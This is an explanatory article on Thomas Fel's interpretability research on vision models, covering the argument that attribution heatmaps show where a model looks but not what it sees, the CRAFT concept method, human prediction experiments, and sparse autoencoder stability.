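# Thomas Fel on concept-based explanations and the limits of attribution

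## The argument that attribution maps show where a model looks but not what it sees

Thomas Fel researches interpretability, the study of how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. He works mainly on vision models, which take images as input. He wrote his doctorate under Thomas Serre, a visual neuroscientist at Brown University, and defended it in July 2024. That September he began a research fellowship at Harvard's Kempner Institute. Lang (2026) interviewed him for the institute in *A Beautiful Puzzle*, shortly before he left for Goodfire, an interpretability research company he joined in 2026.

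To explain why a classifier gave a photograph a certain label, researchers most often colour the photograph according to how much each region contributed. Much of Fel's work rests on the argument, made in his doctoral thesis *Sparks of Explainability* (2024), that such a heatmap shows where the model looks but not what it sees there. A model "looks" at a region when the pixels in it affect the output, and what it "sees" is whichever property of those pixels produces the effect. Fel tries to identify that property by extracting concepts, which are recurring patterns in the network's internal activity.

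### From pixels to a class score

An image enters a classifier as a grid of numbers, the brightness values of its pixels. Each unit in the first layer multiplies some of those numbers by learned weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. The next layer does the same with the first layer's results, and so on through the network. The numbers a layer computes for an image are called the layer's activations. The last layer produces one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the prediction. Anyone who has the model can read all of these numbers, but the difficulty is that there are so many of them. ResNet-50, a standard network that Fel often studies, has about 25 million weights.

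We can split the network at some layer and write it as f(x) = h(g(x)), where g turns the image x into activations and h turns those activations into scores.

An attribution map, or saliency map, is a heatmap over the input that scores how much each region contributed to the output. One family of methods uses gradients to estimate how much the class score would change if each pixel changed very slightly. Another covers or blurs parts of the image and records how the score changes. Either kind of map is faithful to the degree that it reflects what drives the model. In the usual test, called deletion, the researcher removes the pixels that the map ranks highest and watches the class score, which should drop quickly. Fel points out that if the researcher "removes" pixels by painting them grey, the test underrates pixels that were already grey, because painting them changes nothing.

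Concept methods work on the activations instead. A concept is usually a direction v in the space of activations, and the more closely an image's activations line up with v, the more strongly the concept is present. Since v is a list of numbers that nobody can interpret directly, researchers show the image patches that trigger the concept most. Early methods tested for concepts that a person had picked beforehand, such as stripes. Fel wanted to find concepts nobody had thought to test for, because a model may rely on shortcuts that would surprise its developers.

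Dictionary learning is a way to search for them. The researcher collects the activations of many images in a table A and looks for a dictionary V of basic patterns and a table of coefficients U such that A ≈ UVᵀ. Each image's activations are then roughly a weighted sum of dictionary patterns, ideally only a few. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that does this. Its first half computes the coefficients and keeps all but a few at zero, and its second half rebuilds the activations from the matching entries of a large learned dictionary.

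A concept can help rebuild a network's activations and still have little effect on its answer. In Fel's example of a St Bernard photographed on a lawn, a "grass" concept may describe the activations well even though the network hardly uses it to recognise the dog. Concept importance is a separate measure of how much a concept contributes to the output.

### The argument step by step

A classifier that tells similar animals apart might produce a heatmap that is brightest over one ear. If the map is faithful, it shows that the ear's pixels moved the score. But an ear has many properties in the same place, and the model may be responding to the fact that it is pointed, round, narrow, or broad at the base. A model that relied on the ear's point and one that relied on its width could produce almost the same heatmap, so the viewer has to guess which property mattered. Viewers will tend to guess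 the feature a person would use, and the map gives them no way to correct a wrong guess.

This argument would hold even if every attribution map were perfectly faithful, so it is separate from the more familiar complaint that the maps are unreliable. Fel makes that complaint too, warning of confirmation bias, where people accept a map because it looks sensible.

How much this limitation matters depends on the task. When a map highlights the background instead of the animal, location alone is enough to expose a bias. Location is less helpful for classes that look alike and differ in the same places, such as dog breeds. Viewers already expect the ears and snout to matter, and need to know which details of them do.

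In *CRAFT*, Fel (2023) introduced a method that automatically extracts a class's concepts. In one example, a ResNet-50 labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon as a shovel, and the two most influential concepts the method returned looked like dirt and ski trousers. Fel suggests that the training photographs of shovels often showed people clearing snow. A viewer with only a heatmap over the astronaut would have had little reason to guess ski trousers.

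The argument began as an attempt to explain why attribution maps had failed to help people with the hardest of three tasks in a human study. Fel proposed two hypotheses. The first is that the model's strategies may be so unlike human ones that no heatmap could make them clear. The remedy would then be to train models whose strategies resemble ours. The second is that the maps convey too little information. The hypotheses are compatible, and Fel pursued both, but the failure alone cannot distinguish between them, so the where/what argument needs other evidence.

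The argument also needs a qualification, and the best source for it is a paper Fel co-wrote. *One Wave To Explain Them All* (Kasmi, Brunetto and colleagues, 2024) traces the problem to the use of pixels rather than to attribution itself. Its method rewrites the image as a sum of wavelets, small wave-like patterns that each have a position and a scale. Because this step is reversible, the method can take the gradient of the class score with respect to the wavelet coefficients instead of the pixels. In the paper's elephant example, the wavelet map shows that the trunk and ears matter, as a pixel map would, but it also splits the evidence there into fine skin texture, mid-sized contours and coarse edges.

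That attribution method gives some information about "what", but only a little. Wavelets are generic building blocks that mathematicians defined in advance, not features the network learned. For the ear, such a map could separate the texture of the fur from the outline, but it would not show whether the outline's point or its width mattered. Fel's claim is therefore safest when limited to heatmaps over pixels, which are the ones most people use.

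### The white railway signals

The thesis applies attribution and then concept-based explanation to one practical case, the classification of French railway signals. The images come from FRSign, a public collection of more than 100,000 labelled images that the research institute IRT SystemX built with partners including the national railway company SNCF. They are frames from video shot on moving trains, and the classifier sorts crops around the signal into six classes. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so Fel put each sequence entirely in either the training set or the test set. His ResNet-50 reached 92% accuracy on the test images.

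He then ran seven attribution methods on it. RISE, SmoothGrad and his own method based on Sobol indices scored best overall on deletion and its reverse, insertion. Sobol indices are a statistical tool for measuring how much of the variation in an output each input accounts for. For red, yellow and violet signals, the maps highlighted the lamps, as one would hope. For white signals, they highlighted areas away from the lamps that varied from one image to the next, even though the model classified these images correctly. Poor maps do not readily explain this, since the best-scoring methods had the same problem. However, Fel computed those scores on 100 random test images, so they do not establish how faithful the maps were for white signals in particular.

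He next used feature visualization, which searches for an artificial image that activates a chosen unit, class score or concept as strongly as possible. The images for red, yellow and violet made sense to him. The ones for white remained cryptic, though one suggested that the model might be using the frame, by which he meant the contour of the light.

Concept extraction gave a more definite answer. When Fel applied CRAFT to the same ResNet-50, the most important concept for the white class appeared to be a shear effect at the borders of the image. A classifier that recognises a white signal by this distortion has learned something about how the images were made, and it could fail on images from another source. Fel suspects a bias in the dataset and recommends collecting a broader range of images.

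This case is the thesis's most concrete illustration of the gap between "where" and "what", but the evidence is visual inspection and seems suggestive at most. "Shear effect" is Fel's name for what the top patches have in common, so this step also involves a human guess. He says the finding confirms his earlier hypothesis, but the contour of a lamp is not the same as the border of an image, even if a tight crop brings them close together. In his account of the case, he doesn't report the direct test of removing or straightening the borders to see whether the white score collapsed.

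*(Correction to the paragraph above: I let a first-person aside slip into its opening sentence, which should read: "This is the thesis's most concrete illustration of the gap between 'where' and 'what', but the evidence is visual inspection.")*

The maps were useful in this case. They indicated a possible problem, and for the red and orange signals, concepts added little to what the maps had already suggested.

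Fel noticed that some of the less important concepts, ranked below first place for a class, still contributed to its score. He calls them support concepts and shows four, one each for orange, red, yellow and violet. He conjectures that a map highlighting the most important areas can hide these secondary influences, some of which may be shortcuts. A map that highlights a red signal could then look reassuring even though part of the score came from something else. He proposes this idea for future work. A few lines later he writes that the analysis "confirms" the critical role of support concepts, but four examples are too few to confirm it.

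### A case for combining methods

Fel has made the argument in similar terms since 2021. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) reported the human study in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* and called for "complementary approaches" that give people a different kind of information. The 2023 CRAFT paper also describes concepts as complementary to attribution. In *Some new directions for Explainable AI*, a tutorial that Fel co-taught, Hudelot, Ouerdane and colleagues (2024) asked "Turning the Page on Attribution Methods ?" They then listed his two hypotheses, with a footnote that limits the failure of attribution to complex scenarios. According to an attendee's notes, *Rethinking deep vision interpretability*, Fel drew the same contrast in a 2025 award talk at GRETSI, a French signal-processing conference.

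Fel himself has not abandoned attribution. The publication list in ML Anthology's *Fel, Thomas* includes new attribution methods from 2021, 2022 and 2023, and two more from 2024 and 2025, well after CRAFT. In the thesis he calls attribution a valuable tool for checking that a model relies on plausible features, and he advises readers to compare maps from different families of methods.

Fel objects to the separation of attribution, concept extraction and feature visualization, which developed independently. He wants researchers to use them on the same model and interpret the results together. Dictionary learning supplies the candidate concepts. Attribution then estimates how much each concept matters to the output and traces it back to the pixels where it occurs. Feature visualization adds a synthetic picture of the concept to compare with the real image patches. In *A Holistic Approach to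 Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (2023), Fel and his co-authors treat concept importance as a general form of attribution that scores concepts instead of pixels.

LENS, an interactive website, puts the combination into practice. Fel announced it in February 2024, asking how much of a ResNet-50 modern tools could explain together. It displays the main concepts for each of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, and holds more than 10,000 in all. Fel wrote in the thesis a few months later that a full understanding of a ResNet-50 was still a long way off.

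## Experiments on whether explanations help people predict a model

Fel's where/what argument came out of a study of whether heatmaps are useful to people. Colin and colleagues reasoned that a person who understands a classifier should be able to predict its output on new images. They taught people about a classifier with and without explanations, then compared their predictions. Fel later tested his own concept method, CRAFT, the same way. It did very well on one task and slightly better than the best heatmaps on another. On the task that had prompted the where/what argument, people did worse with CRAFT than with no explanation.

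### The Utility experiment

Colin and colleagues recruited 1,150 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Three times, each participant studied five images along with the classifier's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new images. A baseline group saw only images and answers. Six groups also saw an attribution map for each image they studied, with a different attribution method for each group. An eighth group saw a control map instead, which marked the parts of the image most likely to catch the eye and did not depend on the classifier. This tested whether any heatmap would help simply by making people pay more attention.

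Participants saw no explanations during the test, because a map can reveal the model's prediction without helping anyone understand the model. In the extreme case, participants could get a perfect score from a "map" that only encoded the prediction. They could look back at the latest training images, so they didn't have to rely on memory. The researchers excluded anyone who failed a practice round, a quiz on the instructions, or a test question that repeated a training image. That left 723 people, about 30 per group in each of three tasks.

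The Utility score after K training images is

Utility-K = P(ψ⁽ᴷ⁾(x) = f(x)) / P(ψ⁽⁰⁾(x) = f(x))

Here f(x) is the classifier's answer for a new image x, ψ⁽ᴷ⁾ is a person who trained with explanations, and ψ⁽⁰⁾ is a person who trained on the same images without them. The overall score combines the three sessions, and a score above 1 means the explanations helped. The score doesn't depend on what the image really shows, so participants had to predict the classifier's mistakes too.

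In the husky/wolf task, the classifier had learned to judge by the background, such as snow or grass. It was wrong on half of the images, so someone who predicted its answer by naming the animal would be right 50% of the time. Grad-CAM, which produces coarse heatmaps from the network's last convolutional layer, reached a Utility score of 1.34. Occlusion (1.22) and SmoothGrad (1.20) also gave statistically significant improvements.

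The leaf task used two plant families that people cannot tell apart by leaf shape, so they had to notice veins or margins. Three methods helped significantly, with scores between 1.11 and 1.13. One of them, a simple gradient method called Saliency, had been among the worst on the husky/wolf task. Colin and colleagues suspect that fine-grained maps suit fine features like veins, while coarse maps suit backgrounds.

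For the last task, participants had to predict when a ResNet-50 would confuse kit foxes with red foxes. The researchers again chose images so that half of the model's answers were wrong. None of the six methods beat the baseline. People without explanations averaged 60% on this task and 62% on the husky/wolf task, so the foxes were not much harder.

### Three possible causes of the failure

One possible explanation for the fox result was that the maps misrepresented the classifier. Colin and colleagues scored the maps for faithfulness with deletion and checked the result with two other measures, but found no pattern in the scores that could explain it. On the two tasks where maps did help, the least useful methods ranked among the best on faithfulness. This was awkward for the field because researchers mostly rely on such scores to compare methods.

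Faithfulness may still matter, because the six methods also produce maps that differ in detail and visual clutter, and these differences could mask an effect. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, avoided this problem by simulating both the data and the classifier. They showed 200 people curves on which one stretch decided the classifier's answer, with highlights that overlapped that stretch by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. Unlike Colin and colleagues, they kept the highlights visible during the test. People predicted less accurately at 70% than at 100%, but 55% was no worse than 70%, and the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Large errors in an explanation seem to matter, but a small gain on a faithfulness score may make no difference to the user.

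Colin and colleagues also considered whether some maps were too complicated to read. They estimated complexity by how well each map compressed as a JPEG file. Simpler maps were more useful in the husky/wolf task, but the leaf results were inconclusive, and the fox maps were not noticeably more complex than the rest.

The remaining hypothesis was that heatmaps fail when the regions they highlight look alike in both classes. To test this, Colin and colleagues cut out the highlighted patches and compared them across classes with LPIPS, which approximates human judgements of similarity. The more alike the patches looked, the less useful the heatmaps tended to be. Similarity scores ranged from 0.378 to 0.410 for the foxes, compared with 0.241 to 0.309 for husky/wolf. They suggest that heatmaps may stop being useful when similarity exceeds some threshold.

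This is weak support for the "what" explanation. The correlation has 18 points, one for each method on each task, but they come from only three tasks, and heatmaps failed on just one of them. That task also differed from the others in ways unrelated to similarity. Its classifier had learned 1,000 classes, and the images showed the errors of a capable model instead of the effects of a deliberately biased dataset. Those errors may not follow a simple rule that anyone could learn.

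The threshold also has an exception, the Integrated Gradients method. Its leaf patches had a similarity score of 0.411, higher than any of the fox scores, yet its maps significantly helped people with the leaves.

### How CRAFT extracts concepts

A better test of the hypothesis is to give people the missing information and see whether their predictions improve. Fel designed CRAFT to supply that information. The method starts with images that the classifier assigns to a class, including those it misclassifies, because using only correct answers could hide the model's biases. It cuts these images into crops and records each crop's activations at a late layer of the network.

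CRAFT then uses non-negative matrix factorization to factor the table of activations into a dictionary of concepts and a table of strengths, neither of which contains negative numbers. Concepts can therefore only add to one another and never cancel out, which tends to produce recognisable parts. For the class "chain saw", the concepts appeared to include the engine, the blade, a human head and a tree trunk. To find the concepts in a new image, CRAFT keeps the dictionary fixed and calculates the non-negative strengths that best rebuild the image's activations.

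Some concepts mix different things together. A classifier's late layers give all images of a class similar activations, so they can merge things that earlier layers kept apart. When a concept is hard to interpret, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops where the concept is strongest and factors their activations again, this time from an earlier layer.

Fel tested this step on 73 volunteers, who had to spot the one crop out of five that belonged to a different concept. Among people without machine-learning expertise, accuracy rose from 61% for the original concepts to 67% for the sub-concepts. Experts improved from 70% to 75%, but that difference was not statistically significant. The task measures whether people can recognize a group of crops as one concept, which is easier than predicting a classifier's output.

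The next step is to rank the concepts by importance. CRAFT multiplies the strength of each concept by a random number Mᵢ between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations and runs them through the rest of the network to get a class score Y. After many repetitions, it calculates the total Sobol index of each concept:

Sᵢ = E[Var(Y | all M except Mᵢ)] / Var(Y)

To compute the index, one holds the other concepts fixed, measures how much the score varies when only concept i changes, averages this over many settings of the others, and divides by the score's total variance. If the score were 3M₁ + M₂, the index would be 0.9 for the first concept and 0.1 for the second. The index also counts effects that a concept has only in combination with others.

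Finally, CRAFT draws a heatmap for each concept. An ordinary gradient map needs the derivative of an output with respect to the pixels, but a concept's strength comes from solving an optimisation problem, not from a layer of the network. CRAFT therefore computes the derivative using the implicit function theorem, which gives the derivative of a solution from the conditions the solution must satisfy. Any gradient-based attribution method can then locate the concept in the image.

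### Concepts helped with the wolves but not with the foxes

Fel ran the Utility experiment with three new groups per task. One saw CRAFT's concepts with their heatmaps, another saw the concepts alone, and a third saw the output of ACE, an earlier method that clusters image segments into concepts.

On husky/wolf, people who trained with CRAFT predicted 90.6%, 97.3% and 95.5% of the classifier's answers in the three sessions, an average of 94.5%. Without explanations, the figures were 55.7%, 66.2% and 62.9%, an average of 61.6%. Dividing the first average by the second gives a Utility score of 1.53, well above Grad-CAM's 1.34.

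| Explanation | Husky/wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Control map | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Saliency | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Gradient × Input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| CRAFT, concepts only | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
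| CRAFT | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |

The advantage on leaves, 1.15 against 1.13 for the best maps, amounts to only about a quarter of one image out of the 21 each participant judged. Fel also reused the baseline and heatmap results from the original study and recruited new people only for the concept groups, which had 22 to 32 members each. Differences between the two sets of participants could easily produce a gap that small, though they are unlikely to explain a jump from 62% to 94%.

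Concepts without heatmaps scored 1.38 on husky/wolf, hardly more than Grad-CAM, which shows which parts of the image mattered but not what the model detected there. The big gain came from showing people both what and where. This fits Fel's view that the methods complement each other better than it fits the idea that concepts should replace heatmaps.

On the foxes, CRAFT scored 0.87. People who used it predicted 52% of the classifier's answers, barely better than someone who ignored the classifier and correctly named the animal. Every heatmap and the uninformative control map scored higher.

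This result is a serious problem for Fel's proposal that heatmaps failed on the foxes because they left out the "what". If that were the main reason, concepts should have helped most with the foxes, but they helped most with the wolves, where heatmaps already worked. Fel acknowledges that no method had beaten the baseline on foxes and that the problem needs more work.

CRAFT may have identified the wrong concepts. It analyses one class at a time and does not search for the details that separate two classes, so it might return ears and fur for both foxes. To show that this was the problem, someone would have to find the distinguishing details and demonstrate that they help people.

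### A second team's results

In *VisionLogic*, Geng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) repeated the protocol with 465 people and got a very different result for CRAFT. It scored 0.89 on husky/wolf, not significantly different from the baseline. It scored 0.92 on the foxes and 1.00 on an otter/beaver task, which replaced the leaves task because that dataset was no longer available.

The two studies differed too much for this to be a straightforward failure to replicate. Geng and colleagues compared CRAFT with their own method and showed every explanation as boxes drawn on the image, which kept the comparison even. But a box mainly shows where a concept is, so this format may have removed much of what made CRAFT useful. Their tasks were also different and left less room for improvement, because people without explanations already predicted 84% to 89% of the fox answers, against about 60% in the original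 study. Still, the large husky/wolf gain now rests on one experiment by CRAFT's developers, and it may depend heavily on how people see the concepts.

The new method, VisionLogic, blurs parts of an image until a chosen internal feature switches off, then shows people the part whose blurring switched it off. It scored 1.25 on husky/wolf, significantly above the baseline, but only 0.98 on the foxes. Two separate teams have now tested heatmaps and three kinds of concept explanation on the foxes, and none has helped people predict the model.

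### Other ways to explain the fox result

Fel also hypothesized that the problem lies in the classifier, and that a heatmap might be enough if the classifier relied on the features people expect. In his thesis, he describes harmonization, a training routine that rewards a model for matching human explanations as well as for giving correct answers. The resulting models adopted more human-like strategies and became more accurate. He also studied 1-Lipschitz networks, whose output cannot change by more than the input does, and found a link between this robustness and explanations that agree with human reasoning.

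These results make the hypothesis plausible, but a model that agrees with human explanations may still be hard to predict. A direct test would be to repeat the fox task with a harmonized classifier and see whether ordinary heatmaps start to help people predict its outputs.

Another possibility is that the heatmaps of 2021 were not good enough. Fel has also worked on improving them. In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and their co-authors filtered high-frequency noise out of gradient maps, which improved the maps' faithfulness scores. The wavelet method from *One Wave To Explain Them All* adds some information about texture and scale. But faithfulness scores predicted usefulness poorly, so only a new human experiment could show whether either method helps people predict the model on the fox images.

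Concept relevance propagation, which Achtibat and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines attribution with concept-based explanation. Ordinary relevance propagation divides the class score among the units of each layer, working backwards until it reaches the pixels. The concept version restricts this backward pass to one internal unit at a time, which gives a separate heatmap for each unit, and adds example images in which that unit mattered most. It therefore uses attribution to show what the model responds to, which is another reason to limit Fel's claim to heatmaps over pixels.

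People may also struggle to use the concepts they get. Ramaswamy and colleagues reported in 2023 that explanations became much less useful beyond 32 concepts. CRAFT's 25 concepts per class are within that limit. But in a user evaluation in *LLEXICORP* (2025), only 61% of responses agreed that the highlighted areas showed where a concept was. Agreement on location and usefulness fell further for concepts ranked second to fifth.

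### Recent studies of how people read concepts

The husky/wolf task may have suited concept-based explanations unusually well, because a crop can show a patch of snow and nothing else. Müller and Klausing (2026), in *When more precision is worse*, studied a harder case. They showed 59 people a simulated AI that judged whether someone near a railway track was in danger. Each explanation was a set of five other images that supposedly activated the AI similarly. If all five had the same background as the original, this suggested that the AI was relying on the background, which was irrelevant to the danger.

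Participants rated the AI almost the same whether the backgrounds were identical (55.0 out of 100) or varied (53.6). Only five people preferred varied backgrounds by at least five points, while 14 preferred identical ones by that margin. An instruction video had warned them that too much similarity could mean the AI would fail on other images. Müller and Klausing suggest that people may have judged whether the features shown mattered to the danger rather than what the AI had learned. The result shows that people can see evidence of a shortcut without rating the AI lower, but it does not contradict CRAFT's success with the wolves, because these participants were not railway experts and did not have to predict the AI.

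Accurate prediction doesn't always show that someone understands a model. Baer and colleagues found that some participants predicted the classifier's outputs accurately but described the wrong pattern when asked what it used. An explanation method could likewise get a high Utility score if participants learned a rule that happens to work on the test images but isn't the one the model uses.

Other researchers measure something closer to whether people recognise concepts. In *ConEx* (2026), 58 people matched a highlighted concept to one of five candidates and described the concepts they recognised in a word or two. Such a test can show that people agree on what a concept is, but not that the concept helps them predict what the model will do.

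Human studies are slow and expensive, so some researchers now use language models in place of human participants. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) extends one such framework to concept explanations and warns that the language models can bypass the explanations. A language model that predicts a classifier well may have done so from the inputs alone, in which case its score is weak evidence that the concepts would help a person.

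## Theory and computed measures of concept quality

CRAFT had mixed results in experiments with people. Fel has also worked on measures computed from a network's activations. To compare extraction methods this way, he first had to show that they all solve versions of the same problem.

### One equation for four methods

*A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* starts from the dictionary-learning approximation A ≈ UVᵀ, where A holds the activations, V the concepts and U their strengths in each image. Every method looks for the U and V that minimise the squared error

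‖A − UVᵀ‖²

and the methods differ only in the constraints they put on U and V:

- K-means clustering, which ACE uses, allows each image exactly one concept, the centre of the cluster it belongs to.
- Principal component analysis (PCA) requires the concepts to be perpendicular to one another.
- Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF), which CRAFT uses, allows no negative numbers in U or V.
- A sparse autoencoder uses a neural network to compute U from A and allows only a few non-zero strengths per image.

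These constraints affect what a method can find. K-means cannot describe an image as both "dog's head" and "grass". PCA finds the directions in which activations vary most, so it can miss the dog's head if every image in the class has one. NMF can combine several parts in one image, which is one reason Fel preferred it at the time.

The paper compares the methods on five measures. Reconstruction error is the size of the difference between UVᵀ and the activations, relative to the size of the activations. Sparsity is the share of strengths that equal zero. For stability, Fel and his co-authors extracted concepts from different subsets of the images, paired them as closely as possible and measured how far the pairs differed. Distribution match compares the overall distribution of the reconstructed activations with that of the real ones. Plausibility measures how far each reconstruction is from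 the nearest real activation.

These are the results for the penultimate layer of a ResNet-50, averaged over ten ImageNet classes. Lower is better in every column except sparsity.

| Method | Reconstruction error | Sparsity | Difference between runs | Distribution mismatch | Distance from real activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.36 |
| K-means | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
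| NMF | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.29 |

Fel and his co-authors concluded that NMF offers the best balance, which is reasonable but depends on how much weight one gives each measure. On this network, NMF is second or tied in every column, without leading any outright. The table also omits SAEs, although the equation includes them.

### Concept importance as attribution

Attribution formulas designed for pixels also work on concepts if we treat the concept strengths u as the input. We rebuild the activations as uVᵀ, and the rest of the network, h, turns them into the score y = h(uVᵀ). Fel and his co-authors showed that earlier concept methods already did this, since ACE's importance score is a gradient and CRAFT's is a Sobol index. They then derived seven more scores from existing attribution methods.

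The faithfulness tests carry over too. In concept deletion, the researcher sets the strengths to zero one at a time, starting with the concept ranked most important, and records the class score after each step. If the ranking is good, the score falls quickly. Concept insertion starts with every strength at zero and adds the most important concepts first, so the score should rise quickly. A third test removes random groups of concepts and checks whether the score drops in proportion to their total importance.

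At the penultimate layer, we can work out the best possible ranking exactly. The class score there, before the network converts it into a probability, is a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant. It is therefore also a weighted sum of the concept strengths:

y = u₁w₁ + u₂w₂ + … + uₖwₖ + b

Here wᵢ is the effect of one unit of concept i on the score. Deleting concept i lowers the score by uᵢwᵢ, whichever other concepts the researcher has already deleted, so the best deletion order is from the largest contribution to the smallest.

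Suppose an image has concept strengths (3, 0.5, 2), the weights are (1, 4, 0.5) and the constant is zero. The contributions are 3, 2 and 1, which sum to a score of 6. Deleting the concepts in that order takes the score from 6 to 3, then 1, then 0. The gradient contains only the weights, so it ranks the second concept first, and deleting the concepts in the gradient's order takes the score from 6 to 4, then 1, then 0. The gradient is right that the score is most sensitive to the second concept, but this image contains little of it.

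Four of the methods (Gradient × Input, Integrated Gradients, Occlusion and RISE) rank concepts by uᵢwᵢ at this layer, and *A Holistic Approach* proves that they are optimal on all three tests. SmoothGrad averages gradients, so here it has the same flaw as the gradient. CRAFT's Sobol index, which is not one of the four, is proportional to the square of the contribution in a linear model. Squaring gives the right order in this example but loses the sign, so a concept that lowered the score by 3 would tie with one that raised it by 3.

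The proof takes the dictionary as given and concerns the score of the rebuilt activations. The reconstruction error for NMF on ResNet-50 is large, at 0.57. If the classifier relies on something the dictionary misses, deleting concepts in any order won't reveal it. Setting a concept's strength to zero can also produce activations that no real image would produce.

These tests also cannot show whether a person has named a concept correctly. In the astronaut example, the deletion curve would be identical whether we called the concept "ski trousers", "padded fabric" or "legs". To choose between those names, someone would have to find or make images that contain one without the others.

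### The case for large dictionaries

Scoring concepts for individual images also lets researchers group images by the concept that contributed most. For the class "lemon", peel texture was the top concept in 90% of the images. When the top concept was a pile of round yellow objects, the classifier was right only 40% of the time. The LENS website shows these groupings for every class.

LENS also reflects Fel's preference for expanding activations into many concepts instead of compressing them into a few. The penultimate layer of a ResNet-50 has 2,048 units, so at most 2,048 directions in it can be mutually perpendicular. PCA usually keeps far fewer. But a network could represent more features than it has units, which researchers call superposition, if only a few features are active at a time, because their directions could then overlap with little interference. If this occurs, a small dictionary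 must merge some features or leave them out, and only a dictionary with more entries than units could list them all.

LENS has more than 10,000 concepts, about five times the number of units. But it pools small dictionaries extracted separately for each class, so a concept like grass could appear in many of them under slightly different directions. The total therefore isn't strong evidence that the network has 10,000 distinct features. An SAE avoids this duplication by learning one large dictionary for all classes. In a dictionary of 16,000 concepts, Fel's team later found one that was active on barbers but not on their customers. A dictionary of twenty would probably not have room for one so specific.

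### Two training runs, two dictionaries

Large dictionaries are unstable across training runs. In a March 2025 post, Fel wrote that if you train a vision SAE twice, only about 30% of the learned concepts will match. It is hard to argue that the network uses a concept that disappears when the random seed changes.

The post announced a paper, *Archetypal SAE*, that gives a different figure. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs, which keep only the K largest strengths for each input, on DINOv2, a vision model that Meta trained without labels. They paired the concepts from two runs one to one and averaged the cosine similarity of the pairs, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The average was 0.54, which they took, as a first approximation, to mean that half the concepts reappear in the second run and half are new. But the average would be the same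 if every concept had turned by 57 degrees, so it doesn't show how many concepts match. The post gives no threshold for a match, and the two figures are not directly comparable.

Researchers found the same problem in language models. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose changed the random starting weights and kept the order of the data fixed. They found TopK SAEs more sensitive to the starting weights than SAEs with an L1 penalty, which limits the total strength of the concepts instead of their number. The DINOv2 results fit that pattern, with 0.71 for the L1 version and 0.54 for TopK. Song and colleagues, however, found TopK more consistent. Brzozowski and Chung write in *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) that part of the disagreement may come from differences in how many dictionary entries never activate.

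The training procedure seems to matter a great deal. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, measured an average similarity of 0.84 for TopK SAEs on DINOv2 and 0.81 on Pythia-160M, a small language model. Their dictionary size and sparsity level differed from those of Fel's team, and they used a standard recipe that includes careful initialization and a penalty against unused entries. So the instability is real, but the 30% figure is not a fixed property of vision SAEs.

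### Archetypal SAE

Fel and colleagues suggest that ordinary SAEs are unstable because their dictionary entries can point anywhere. Each training step pulls an entry towards the data, but also moves it in a way that depends on the current dictionary, and therefore on the dictionary's random starting values. Their remedy draws on archetypal analysis, a statistical method introduced by Cutler and Breiman in 1994, and requires every dictionary entry to be a weighted average of real activations, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. An entry might be 70% of one activation and 30% of another, but it cannot lie outside the region that the data span.

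Averaging over hundreds of millions of activations would be too expensive, so the team first used K-means to summarise them as 32,000 cluster centres, C. The dictionary is then

Vᵀ = WC + Λ

where each row of W holds the weights for one entry. In the strict version, A-SAE, Λ is zero. The relaxed version, RA-SAE, lets each entry move a small distance, at most δ, away from its weighted average. This helps because cluster centres rarely include the most extreme activations.

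The team tested five vision models: DINOv2, SigLIP, ViT, ConvNeXt and ResNet-50. They trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million images for 50 passes. The table shows results for DINOv2 with 2,000 concepts. Semi-NMF and convex NMF are variants of NMF that can handle negative activations.

| Method | Variance explained | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| SAE with L1 penalty | 83.9% | 0.71 |
| TopK SAE | 89.5% | 0.54 |
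| JumpReLU SAE | 89.9% | 0.54 |
| Semi-NMF | 67.4% | 0.93 |
| Convex NMF | 55.5% | 0.93 |
| RA-SAE | 89.3% | 0.93 |

On these figures, RA-SAE is as stable as the older methods and loses almost no accuracy. The two most similar entries in its dictionary have a cosine similarity of 0.97, against 0.73 for TopK, so at least two entries are near-duplicates. This may be harmless, because, as Costa and Tolooshams (2026) point out in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, overlap between two concepts affects a reconstruction only if both are active at once.

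The paper also gives a mathematical bound on how far apart two archetypal dictionaries can be, but the bound is weak. Even when both runs use exactly the same data, it is large and grows with the size of the dataset. It shows that both dictionaries stay within the same region, but not that the two runs produce the same dictionary.

### Benchmarks for whether the concepts are right

A method that always returned the same useless dictionary would be perfectly stable. Fel and colleagues therefore added two benchmarks that compare concepts with a known answer.

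The plausibility benchmark compares dictionary entries with the classifier's final weights, which give each class a direction in activation space that raises its score. For each class, the benchmark finds the entry closest to that direction, then averages the similarity over all classes. With 32,000 entries, RA-SAE with δ = 1 scored 0.62 on ResNet-50, 0.50 on ViT and 0.56 on ConvNeXt, while TopK scored 0.31, 0.29 and 0.17. But the advantage depends on the settings. On ConvNeXt with 512 entries, RA-SAE with the same δ scored 0.12, below TopK's 0.17.

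This test may favour archetypal dictionaries for a reason that has little to do with concepts. Late layers give images of one class similar activations, so an average of real activations could easily lie near a class direction. A dictionary could also find the direction for "rabbit" without finding those for the ears and fur that the network might use to recognise one.

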